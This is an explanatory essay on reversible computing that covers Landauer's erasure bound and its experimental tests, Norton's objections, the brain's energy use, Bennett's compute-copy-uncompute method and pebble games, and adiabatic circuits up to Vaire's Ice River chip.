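# Reversible computing and the energy cost of running a mind

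## Why computing costs energy, and what that has to do with minds

Reversible computing is a way of designing computers so that no step of a computation destroys information. Interest in it comes from Landauer's principle in physics, which holds that a computer must release at least a small amount of heat each time it erases a bit (a single 0 or 1). Ordinary computers erase bits all the time, and a machine that didn't could in principle run on far less energy.

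If conscious experience can run on a computer, a civilisation's finite supply of usable energy may limit how much experience there can be. If each moment of experience requires some minimum amount of energy, the supply caps the total amount of experience, and so of suffering. But if the energy required can fall towards zero, energy may not set the limit.

The question rests on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a process is organised and not on the material that carries it out. On this view, an emulation (a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would) could have experiences just as the brain does. Philosophers dispute this. If experience needs living neurons, the energy cost of computing has no bearing on how much experience there can be.

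### Merging two states into one

In a 1949 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann said that computing requires at least kT ln 2 of energy for every elementary act of information, whether deciding between two alternatives or passing on a signal. k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the computer's temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) cites the remark as typical of early thinking. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, applied the same figure only to operations that lose information.

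*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives the figure by counting states. The memory is a single particle in a landscape with two wells, where the left well stands for 0 and the right for 1. Entropy measures how many states are open to a system, and for W equally likely states it is k ln W. Before the reset, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2. After a reset to 0, only one state is possible, so the entropy is k ln 1, or zero, and the memory has lost k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it by taking in heat. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

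The price therefore depends on temperature:

| Surroundings | Temperature | kT ln 2 | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Human body | 310 K | 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep space | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |

In surroundings as cold as deep space, a joule can erase about 110 times as many bits as it can in a warm room.

Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, give a more general version of the bound that covers any system in contact with any number of heat reservoirs. The heat flowing into each reservoir, divided by that reservoir's temperature and summed over all the reservoirs, is at least the drop in the system's entropy. The minimum heat released by resetting a bit therefore depends on how uncertain the bit was. A bit that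 is certain to be 0 has no entropy to lose, so resetting it need not release any heat. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.33k, and the minimum heat for resetting it is less than half that for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### Two senses of "reversible"

Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, insist on separating the logic of an operation from the physics of the device that performs it. An operation is logically reversible if no two inputs lead to the same output, so the output determines the input. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is logically reversible. An AND gate is not, because it gives 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. If all four inputs are equally likely, the input has two bits of entropy and the output has about 0.81. A machine that discards the inputs must release at least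 the heat corresponding to the missing 1.19 bits, about 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ J at room temperature. A machine that keeps them need not release this heat unless it later erases them, and Bennett built on this kind of record-keeping to show that a computer can avoid erasure altogether.

A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if the total entropy of the system and its surroundings stays the same. A NOT gate in an ordinary chip does not meet this condition, because the circuit turns electrical energy into heat every time it switches. Logical reversibility removes only one reason for a device to give off heat. The device can still give off heat because of friction, electrical resistance or operating quickly.

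When a random bit is erased very slowly, the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy and the surroundings gain k ln 2, so the total does not change. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) accordingly describes the heat as passing to the surroundings reversibly. But the bits inside a computer are seldom random in this way, because they result from earlier steps that the machine could have undone. Erasing them turns a recoverable pattern into the random motion of molecules. This is dissipation, a net rise in entropy in which useful energy is permanently lost. Bennett suspects that the early writers thought every step of a computation had to use up energy because they did not clearly distinguish dissipation from a reversible transfer of entropy.

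### Testing the principle

For half a century nobody could test any of this, because heats of 10⁻²¹ J are far too small to measure directly. The physicist Ken Sekimoto then found a way to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces acting on it. Bérut and colleagues used his method in the first test, published in 2012. They held a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water with a laser that jumped 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart. This created two energy wells, and the well the bead was in represented the value of the bit. With the barrier between the wells above 8 kT, the bead would stay in one well for about 3,000 seconds on average. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again.

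The experimenters ran a few hundred erasures at each speed. The slower the drag, the less heat the bead gave off, and the fitted curve levelled out at 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. The agreement is good but somewhat indirect. Even at best, about one erasure in twenty failed, and the minimum heat is lower for a reset that sometimes fails (0.19 kT at 80% success). The experimenters therefore averaged only the runs in which the bead ended in the right well.

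Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem. A camera located a 200-nanometre particle every hundredth of a second, and electrodes pushed it as if it sat in an energy landscape with two wells, whose shape the experimenters controlled. With a barrier of 13 kT the erasures were complete, and the work, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. As a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but without the tilt that pushes the particle into one well. The particle had two possible states both before and after this cycle, so no information was lost, and the work came to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is the better evidence for the principle, because it ties the work to merging states rather than to handling the particle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an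 experiment with a similar result, in which moving electric charge across a resistor without destroying information dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, studied how the speed of an erasure affects the energy it takes, using a tiny vibrating beam as the memory. Slow erasures on this device meet the bound of 0.69 kT with an uncertainty of 1%. Faster ones take extra energy, in inverse proportion to the time allowed. An erasure that lasts ten vibrations of the beam takes roughly 0.4 kT extra. When the erasure is shorter than about two vibrations, the beam has no time to shed its heat, and even an ideal procedure would take at least kT.

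Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit on a similar beam with only 78% of the work the bound requires, but they conclude that the bound still holds. They delayed the moment at which the control circuit switched the beam from one well to the other. Each late switch drew a little energy out of the beam and cooled its motion below room temperature. To switch late, the circuit has to store which well the beam came from, and the measured work doesn't include the energy needed to erase that record. Dago and Bellon point out that with a very long delay the measured work would be zero, and erasing the record would take exactly kT ln 2.

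Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, moved from beads and beams to a silicon cell of the type that makes up most computer memory, a capacitor with a transistor as its gate. They counted the electrons on it one at a time. The heat stayed above the Landauer limit however slowly they worked, and the gap widened as they made the erasure more reliable. The cell's design keeps it from reaching the limit. A capacitor has one energy valley where the bead had two, so a charge that stores a bit is out of equilibrium, and the reset begins by letting that charge run down, which wastes its energy. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint across much of modern electronics, which consists largely of transistors and capacitors.

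### Norton's objections

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has persistently criticized the counting argument. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he objects to its first step, which assigns the memory k ln 2 of entropy because the particle might be in either well. Norton argues that thermodynamic entropy depends on which states the particle can actually reach, not on our ignorance of where it is, and a working memory has to confine the particle to one well. In his view, a reset only has to move the particle. The usual procedure dissipates kT ln 2 of energy because it starts by removing the barrier and letting the particle roam between the wells, a step he calls "ill-advised".

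The experiments cannot show whether every possible procedure must dissipate energy. Bérut, Jun, Barros and their colleagues all lowered the barrier first, so they measured only the energy dissipated by that procedure. Answering the general question requires a proof.

The physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan replied to Norton in a letter to the journal Inference (2019). They argued that to relocate the particle without waste, one has to slide it over if it is on the right and leave it alone if it is on the left. Whatever chooses between those two routines must hold a copy of the bit, so the information has only moved elsewhere. Ladyman and Robertson had made a related point about logic, that an operation that depends on the value of a bit needs a separate bit to control it, and a bit cannot control its own reset. Norton answered Jordan and Manikandan that familiar computers happen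 to work this way, but that this does not show every eraser must.

Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, concedes to Norton that the literature is "a bit of a mess" and offers a cleaner proof. It assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, with no correlation to the memory, and that the eraser follows a fixed programme whatever the bit's value. Let D₀ be the average dissipation when the bit starts as 0, and D₁ the average when it starts as 1. Then

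e^(−D₀/kT) + e^(−D₁/kT) ≤ 1.

If the two dissipations are equal, each must be at least kT ln 2. An eraser can dissipate less than this on one value only if it dissipates more on the other. One that dissipates 0.01 kT resetting a 0, for example, must dissipate at least 4.6 kT resetting a 1. The inequality applies to definite starting states, so it does not treat ignorance as entropy, which seems to answer that part of Norton's complaint. The requirement that the eraser run a fixed programme is still disputed. It seems a fair requirement for a computer, because any part that inspects the bit and picks a routine is itself part of the machine.

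Norton (2025) adds in *Too Good to be True* that the literature contains no procedure that erases lopsided data for less than k ln 2 of entropy, although the general formula allows it. Myrvold's example appears to be such a procedure. He takes a single gas molecule in a box with a movable partition, and shifts the partition before removing it. If a bit is 0 nine times out of ten, shifting the partition to leave nine tenths of the box on the 0 side reduces the average energy needed to 0.33 kT, provided that the partition can move reversibly.

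Norton doubts that it can, and this is his more serious objection. At the scale of molecules, a process close to equilibrium is about as likely to slip back as to go forward. For completion to be 20 times likelier than failure, each step must create k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k, whatever logical operation it performs. That is more than four times the Landauer figure. In their joint note *On Norton's “…Shook…” and Myrvold's “Shakin'…”* (2023), Myrvold and Norton agree that their results are compatible, because Norton counts the entropy that the driving apparatus creates and Myrvold leaves it out. The objection does little harm to Landauer's principle, which would still give a true minimum for part of the entropy created. It is a greater threat to reversible computing, because it implies that every separate step a machine has to complete creates entropy, even if the step erases nothing.

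### How many bits could a brain erase?

A human brain uses about 20 watts and works at 310 K. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J, so the brain's power is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The brain probably performs far fewer. Bennett estimates that a neuron dissipates about 10¹¹ kT each time it fires, enough for some 140 billion erasures, and attributes this to the neuron's large size. The molecular machinery that copies DNA dissipates only 20 to 100 kT for each nucleotide it adds.

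Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, took a similar view in an interview about the brain's computing power, according to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020). He thought it reasonable to use Landauer's principle to set an upper bound on the brain's erasures. He said most biological signalling dissipates a lot of energy, as when neurons release packets of chemicals, drive ions through channels and send pulses along their fibres. Reversible machines can use inertia to carry a signal onward with little energy loss, whereas the brain relies on diffusion. Frank saw no evidence of anything in biology like what reversible-computing engineers are trying to achieve.

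Some of the waste comes from constraints that brains share with computers. Both must finish quickly, which forces them far from equilibrium, and both consist of parts that act on local information. Wolpert and colleagues show why relying on local information wastes energy. Suppose two memory cells hold copies of the same bit. Together they contain one bit of entropy, but two erasers that each see only one cell will use the energy needed to erase two bits. For reasons like this, Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound almost useless for predicting how much energy a real computer will use.

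The brain performs at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, a limit that does not count processes that lose no information. Frank thought the brain might contain some chemical processes that are nearly of this kind, perhaps in the slow upkeep of cells or the gradual adjustment of connections, but he expected them to make only a small difference to the work of simulating a brain. On the functionalist view, an emulation has to preserve the organisation of the brain's processes, but it need not copy their wastefulness. That organisation may require fewer erasures than the brain performs, and Landauer's principle does not rule out that it requires none.

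## How to compute without erasing anything

### Gates that lose nothing

An AND gate loses information because it turns two bits into one. *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (American Scientist, 2017) explains that a reversible circuit has the same number of outputs as inputs.

The two standard examples of reversible gates each have three inputs and three outputs. The Toffoli gate leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. The Fredkin gate leaves the first bit unchanged and swaps the other two if the first is 1. The Fredkin gate comes from the model of computing in *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982), in which a gate may move 1s around but never changes how many there are.

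| Input | After a Toffoli gate | After a Fredkin gate |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

Each of the eight patterns appears exactly once in each output column, so the output always determines the input. Applying either gate twice also restores the original input. For example, a second Toffoli gate turns 111 back into 110.

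Either gate computes an AND when its third input is set to 0. The third output is then the AND of the first two inputs, which is 1 for the input 110 and 0 for 000, 010 and 100. The three inputs that give 0 pass through the gate unchanged, so the other two outputs still distinguish them and the operation remains reversible.

With its third input set to 1, the Toffoli gate computes NAND, the opposite of AND, from which engineers can build every other logical operation. With the first input at 1 and the third at 0, it copies the second bit onto the third. A circuit of Toffoli gates can therefore compute anything an ordinary circuit can, but each AND uses up a fresh 0 and leaves extra bits behind. These extra bits, called garbage, are intermediate results that the machine must keep unless it erases them.

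### Compute, copy, run backwards

Landauer had considered a computer that saves everything it would otherwise throw away. He objected that the machine would eventually have to erase the record to reuse the memory, so it would only delay releasing the heat. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he concluded that reversible computing was a dead end. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), his younger IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed that the machine can avoid this erasure by running backwards, which clears the record. Fredkin independently discovered the same method, using gates.

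The method has three stages, which a small sum can illustrate. An ordinary program might add 2, 3 and 4 by replacing two numbers at a time with their total, turning 2, 3, 4 into 5, 4 and then into 9. Each replacement loses information, since the 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. The reversible version moves the second number of each pair into a record, so it can later subtract the 3 from the 5 to recover the 2.

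| Stage | Working memory | Record | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 4 | blank | blank |
| Compute: add 2 and 3 | 5, 4 | 3 | blank |
| Compute: add 5 and 4 | 9 | 3, 4 | blank |
| Copy the answer | 9 | 3, 4 | 9 |
| Run backwards: undo the second addition | 5, 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Run backwards: undo the first addition | 2, 3, 4 | blank | 9 |

The last stage is called uncomputation. Running backwards turns the 9 in working memory back into the original numbers, so without the copy no answer would remain.

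Uncomputation empties the record without erasing it in Landauer's sense, because running the computation backward uses each entry to restore an earlier state. In the sum, the 4 moves from the record back into working memory.

Copying the answer is also reversible if the output area starts blank, because each state after the copy then has only one possible predecessor. If the area already held something, the copy would erase it. In his 1982 review, Bennett describes how a tiny magnet could make such a copy. The magnet starts in the 0 direction and moves slowly through a field that frees it to turn. It then moves towards a second magnet, which holds the data, and takes on that magnet's direction. The slower the motion, the less energy the copy dissipates. The same motion in reverse blanks one of two bits known to be identical.

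Bennett proved in 1973 that the three stages work for any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can in principle run any program. If the ordinary machine takes n steps to produce an answer l symbols long, the reversible one takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. Bennett splits each original step into two simpler ones, so the reversible method itself only about doubles the number of steps. A million-step computation with a ten-symbol answer takes 4,000,045 of these simpler steps. The record takes up n + 1 squares of tape, or 1,000,001 in this example.

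### What the machine still pays for

At the end of the sum, the answer, 9, occupies four bits of memory that used to be blank. The machine can make them blank again by uncomputing the 9, but then it no longer has the answer. Otherwise it must erase the 9. If all sixteen values of those bits were equally likely, erasing them would release at least 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ J at room temperature.

A reversible computer can therefore run out of blank memory. Bennett points out that a tape full of zeros can even serve as fuel, because it can do work as its bits become random. The tape supplies negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls below its maximum. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy.

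Gidney (2017), in *Reversible Computation isn't Free*, points out that loading new input overwrites whatever the memory held before, and that a machine exposed to noise must also clear out the errors. For a long computation, loading the input and reading out the answer use very little energy compared with erasing bits at every step.

A general-purpose reversible machine has to keep its input along with the answer, because the answer may not determine the input. A total of 9 could have come from 1, 3 and 5 or from 2, 3 and 4. When the answer does determine the input, the machine can end up with the answer alone. For example, after converting 20 °C to 68 °F by the three stages, the machine holds both numbers. It then runs a second program that calculates Celsius from Fahrenheit, producing another 20. It uses this copy to cancel the original 20, then runs the second program backwards to remove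 the copy, leaving only the 68.

This procedure needs a program for the inverse problem, which may be much slower than the original program. Bennett asked in 1982 whether some invertible function is much easier to compute on an ordinary machine than on any reversible one. He showed that the answer depends on whether some function of this kind is easy to compute but hard to invert.

### The trouble with a full record

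The record gets longer with every step, even if the ordinary program needs little memory. A processor that carried out a billion steps a second and recorded one byte for each would fill about 32 million gigabytes in a year. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) notes that some computations need exponentially more memory once the machine keeps a record.

Bennett's 1973 paper already contains a partial remedy, which is to divide the job into segments. The machine runs one segment, saves the state it has reached, and runs the segment backwards to clear the record before starting on the next. At the end it copies the final answer and reverses the whole sequence, which removes the saved states.

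A job of a million steps on a machine with 100 squares of memory can be divided into 100 segments of 10,000 steps each. The machine then needs 10,000 squares for the record of one segment and another 10,000 for the saved states, or 20,000 in all, while a full record would take a million. In general, n steps on a machine with s squares of memory require about 2√(ns) squares. The machine performs every original step twice forwards and twice backwards.

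### Pebbles on a line

In 1989 Bennett went further by repeatedly dividing the segments into smaller ones. He suggested treating the method as a game, whose rules Li, Tromp and Vitányi set out in *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*. The board is a row of numbered positions, each standing for the state of the computation after that many steps. A pebble on a position means that the machine holds a checkpoint, a saved copy of that complete state. The input is position 0 and always stays in memory. The player may put a pebble on a position, or take one off, only if the position just before it has a pebble.

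The machine needs state 4 to work out state 5, so it must have a checkpoint at 4 both to save a checkpoint at 5 and to remove that checkpoint without erasing it. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, by Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, uses the same procedure for both. The machine computes state 5 from state 4, then flips each bit in the checkpoint's memory where the corresponding bit of the computed state is 1. This writes state 5 into the memory if it was blank, and blanks the memory if it already held state 5. The machine then runs the computation of state 5 backwards to clear its working memory.

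The aim is to finish with a pebble on the last position and nowhere else. For four steps, three pebbles are enough:

| Move | Action | Checkpoints held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Save 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Remove 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Save 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Save 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Remove 3 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Save 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | Remove 2 | 1, 4 |
| 9 | Remove 1 | 4 |

The first three moves leave only checkpoint 2, at the midpoint. Moves 4 to 6 repeat the pattern from the midpoint to the end. The machine needs checkpoint 1 to remove checkpoint 2, so moves 7 to 9 reverse the first three, rebuilding checkpoint 1, removing checkpoint 2, and then removing checkpoint 1. Keeping every checkpoint until the end would take only seven moves but would need four pebbles.

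Longer computations use the same plan. To run twice as many steps, the machine computes to the midpoint, continues to the end, and then undoes the first half. This triples the number of moves and takes one more checkpoint. After k doublings, the machine can reach step 2ᵏ in 3ᵏ moves, using k + 1 checkpoints and leaving no garbage.

For 1,024 steps, which is ten doublings, Bennett's strategy needs 11 checkpoints and 59,049 moves. Saving every step would need 1,024 checkpoints and 2,047 moves. Bennett's strategy uses about 93 times less memory but about 29 times as many moves. Whether that saves energy depends on how much energy each reversible move uses.

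A step in the game can be a long stretch of computing. The machine keeps an ordinary record during the stretch and clears it afterwards. If each stretch contains a million processor steps, the 11 checkpoints cover about a billion processor steps. But longer computations require more moves per step. Reaching position 1,048,576 takes only 21 checkpoints but about 3.5 billion moves, or more than 3,000 for each step of the original computation.

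The machine can also divide each stretch into more than two parts. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, give the general count. With m parts at each of h levels, the machine covers mʰ steps in (2m − 1)ʰ moves, using h(m − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For 1,024 steps, the choices include:

| Parts at each level | Levels | Checkpoints | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
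| 2 | 10 | 11 | 59,049 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16,807 |
| 32 | 2 | 63 | 3,969 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,047 |

Five checkpoints beyond the minimum cut the number of moves by more than two-thirds.

### How much time for how much memory?

In 1990 Robert Levine and Alan Sherman worked out more exactly how much time and memory Bennett's method needs. As Li and colleagues report the result, the method turns an ordinary computation that takes time T and memory S into a reversible one that takes time proportional to T^(1+ε)/S^ε and memory proportional to ε2^(1/ε) × S(1 + log(T/S)). Because ε can be as small as one likes, the running time can grow almost in proportion to the original. But the factor ε2^(1/ε) in the memory grows rapidly as ε shrinks, from about 100 when ε is 0.1 to about 52,000 when ε is 0.05.

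Bennett's strategy wins the pebble game with the fewest possible pebbles. Li and colleagues proved that n pebbles can never get beyond position 2ⁿ − 1, even if the player leaves garbage behind. The limit for finishing and leaving no garbage is 2ⁿ⁻¹, so ten pebbles cannot do the job that Bennett does with eleven.

A player can win in fewer moves than Bennett's strategy takes, because that strategy leaves one pebble unused in its first stage, while the machine is on its way to the midpoint. Knill (1995), in *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game*, found a formula for the fewest possible moves with any number of pebbles. Eight steps with four pebbles take 25 moves, compared with Bennett's 27. For 1,024 steps with 11 pebbles, the formula gives 27,231 moves, less than half of Bennett's 59,049.

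In *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains*, Yokoyama (2026) proved how fast the number of moves grows as computations get longer, and the program Lean checked the proof. With the fewest possible pebbles, the best strategy for n steps takes roughly n^1.33 moves, compared with n^1.58 for Bennett's. Doubling the length of a long computation therefore multiplies the moves by about 2.52 instead of 3.

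Li and Vitányi had conjectured that every reversible simulation of an ordinary computation is essentially a pebble game. In 1997 Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp found a counterexample that needs hardly any extra memory. Their machine explores all the states that could have led to its present one, and all the states that could have led to those, without keeping a record of where it came from. These states form a tree, and the machine goes round it the way a person can walk through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. Each move along the tree has exactly one reverse, so the machine never loses information.

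The tree can be enormous, because a memory of just 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states. In the worst case, the machine's running time is exponential. Lange, McKenzie and Tapp showed that reversibility requires no extra memory if time is unlimited, but their method is too slow for large computations.

Buhrman and colleagues combined the two approaches, using pebbles for the long distances and searching the tree between one pebble and the next. This gives a range of compromises between the memory Bennett's method needs and the exponential time of the tree search. They left open whether a reversible machine could come close to an ordinary one in both time and memory. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives some reason to doubt it, by showing that an ordinary machine can have the advantage when both machines may consult a certain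 black box that answers questions in one step. This is only evidence, because results about black boxes do not always carry over to ordinary computation.

*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) lowered the memory requirements further by proving that a Turing machine can carry out any computation of t steps in memory proportional to √(t log t). The method of Lange, McKenzie and Tapp adds almost no memory, so a reversible machine can do the same, though it may take impractically long.

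*Computing faster with a full memory* (2026) presents algorithms that need little blank memory of their own. They borrow memory already full of other data, add their intermediate results to the numbers stored there, and later subtract them to restore the original data. However, the bound on their running time triples with each layer of multiplications in the calculation. A reversible computer could use this method to do some of its work in memory that holds data that will be needed later.

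With any of these constructions, a reversible machine can carry out any computation that eventually halts. An ordinary machine turns an input x into an answer f(x), while the reversible one outputs both x and f(x) and needs more time, more memory or both. But Bennett noted in 1982 that programmers could already solve many of the equations that describe continuous change, such as the motion of a planet, with reversible methods that took no more time or memory than ordinary ones. If a computation never halts, his three-stage machine never copies an answer or runs backwards, and its record keeps growing.

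## Adiabatic circuits and the hardware built so far

Bennett's methods replace each step of a program with two or more reversible ones, so they save energy only if a reversible step uses much less than an ordinary one. In an electronic chip, that depends mainly on how the circuit changes its voltages.

### Where the heat comes from

A chip holds a 1 by keeping a short length of wire at the supply voltage V, and a 0 by keeping it at zero. The wire and its transistors store charge, so together they act as a capacitor with capacitance C. To turn a 0 into a 1, a transistor connects the wire to the supply, and a charge CV flows in. The supply provides all of this charge at voltage V, which takes energy CV². The capacitor stores only half of that, ½CV², because its voltage averages V/2 as it rises from zero to V. The other half becomes heat in the transistor. When the bit goes back to 0, a second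 transistor drains the wire to ground, and the stored ½CV² becomes heat too.

The heat is ½CV² whatever the transistor's resistance, because halving the resistance doubles the current but halves the time it flows.

An adiabatic circuit changes its voltages gradually and recovers most of the energy that ordinary switching throws away. Its supply rises steadily from zero to V over a time τ. The wire's voltage follows close behind, so there is never much voltage across the transistor. The current is a steady CV/τ. A current I in a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so over the whole ramp the heat is

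(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) CV².

This holds when τ is much longer than RC, roughly the time the wire takes to respond to a change in the supply voltage. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply with the same small loss.

A gate with an output capacitance of 10 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁴ farads), a transistor resistance of 1,000 ohms and a supply of 0.8 volts has an RC time constant of 10 picoseconds. Ordinary switching turns 3,200 attojoules (1 aJ is 10⁻¹⁸ J) into heat, about 1.1 million times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 at room temperature. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, likewise puts ordinary switching about six orders of magnitude above that limit. If the supply instead ramps up over a nanosecond, the loss falls to 64 aJ, one-fiftieth as much.

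### Energy, power and speed

Doubling the ramp time halves the energy lost in each operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so the power, which is energy per second, falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that a clock running at half the speed has "reduced your energy by a factor of four", which is true of the power but not of the energy per operation.

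The article's conclusion is still right. Two chips at half speed do as much work as one at full speed, and each draws a quarter of the power, so the pair draws half. By the same rule, a hundred chips at a hundredth of the speed would together draw a hundredth of the power. Quanta Magazine describes AI as the most promising use because AI computations often run on many processors at once. The method requires buying more chips, and it cannot speed up a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

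### Why slower is not always better

Transistors never switch off completely. A small current leaks through them all the time, and the longer an operation takes, the more energy leaks away. Thornton writes the total loss as

E(τ) ≈ (RC/τ) CV² + E₀ + Pτ,

where P is the leakage power and E₀ is a fixed loss that slowing down does not reduce. Suppose that the gate in the example leaks one nanowatt and has no fixed loss:

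| Ramp time | Loss in resistance | Leakage | Total | Saving over ordinary switching (3,200 aJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 64 aJ | 1 aJ | 65 aJ | 49-fold |
| 8 ns | 8 aJ | 8 aJ | 16 aJ | 200-fold |
| 100 ns | 0.6 aJ | 100 aJ | 101 aJ | 32-fold |
| 1,000 ns | 0.06 aJ | 1,000 aJ | 1,000 aJ | 3-fold |

The best ramp time makes the two losses equal. It is τ = √(RC × CV²/P), or 8 nanoseconds here. With that ramp, the gate still loses about 5,600 times kT ln 2. Less leaky transistors would let the gate run more slowly and efficiently, but the gain grows only with the square root of the reduction in leakage, so cutting leakage a hundredfold makes the best ramp ten times longer and the smallest loss ten times lower.

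Designers can reduce leakage by raising the threshold, the voltage at which a transistor switches on, but a higher threshold causes other losses. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated gates with low and standard thresholds. The low-threshold gates used less energy than the standard ones above about 100 million cycles a second and more below that.

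Because speed matters so much, Thornton argues that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means little unless its speed comes with it.

### Why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic

To recover the charge from a wire, the circuit must connect the wire to a supply at the same voltage and then lower the supply voltage. The supply has to start at V if the wire holds a 1, but a wire holding a 0 is already empty and should stay disconnected. The right connection therefore depends on the bit, so another signal has to carry the bit's value while the wire empties. A reversible circuit always has this signal, because the rest of its state determines the bit.

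Once a circuit has thrown that information away, no single connection suits both cases. The circuit can only drain the wire to ground, which turns any energy stored on it into heat. As Thornton points out, an erasure in an adiabatic circuit therefore dissipates a full switching loss, on the order of CV², which in the example is about a million times more than kT ln 2. This makes reversible logic useful to engineers long before their circuits approach the Landauer limit.

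Łukowski and colleagues simulated gates that waste charge because the information is missing. Each gate runs on a supply that doubles as a clock with four phases. The supply rises while the gate computes its output, holds steady while the next gate reads it, falls to recover the charge, and then stays low. The gate's input signals have gone by the time the supply falls, so the gate must rely on its own outputs to keep the recovery path open. The path closes when the supply drops to the transistor's threshold, and the remaining charge goes to ground. If the threshold in the earlier example were 0.25 volts, this would waste about 310 aJ per cycle however slowly the circuit ran, far more than the 16 aJ lost at the best speed.

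Łukowski and colleagues found two more losses of this kind. Each gate has two outputs, one for the answer and one for its opposite, and both begin to charge before the gate settles which one should be high. The charge on the output that ends up low is wasted. In more complicated gates, charge also gets trapped between transistors. The simulated gates used up to about five times less energy than ordinary ones, at reduced speeds and raised voltages. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated a saving of about ten times for a different adiabatic design in an older 32-nanometre process, even with a pessimistic model of the transistors.

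Another disadvantage of the paired outputs is that one of the two charges and discharges in every cycle, whereas an ordinary gate loses switching energy only when its answer changes. If the answer changes once in ten cycles, the ordinary gate in the example loses 3,200 aJ over those ten cycles. The adiabatic gate ramps up ten times and down ten times, and at 16 aJ for each of the 20 ramps it loses 320 aJ. Its advantage shrinks from 200-fold to tenfold.

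Savings of this size limit which of Bennett's methods are worth using. Keeping a full record takes about two moves for every original step, so a fivefold saving per move would still reduce the total energy used. His memory-saving strategy for 1,024 steps takes about 58 moves for every original step, so with gates only five or ten times more efficient than ordinary ones, it would use more energy than an ordinary computer.

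### Ice River

Engineers have been making adiabatic chips since the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that produced test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything as complex as a commercial processor.

DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle was the power supply. Energy returning from the logic has to be stored until the next cycle, usually in the magnetic field of an inductor, which is a coil of wire. The inductor and the chip's capacitance form a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between the two. The inductor's resistance drains some of that energy every cycle. The fraction lost per cycle is about 2π/Q, where Q is the resonator's quality factor. A resonator with a Q of 100 loses about 6% of its energy per cycle even if the logic loses nothing.

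Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, has such a resonator on the chip itself. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, told Science News that it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply of this type (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). A manufacturer that Vaire has not named made it in a standard 22-nanometre process.

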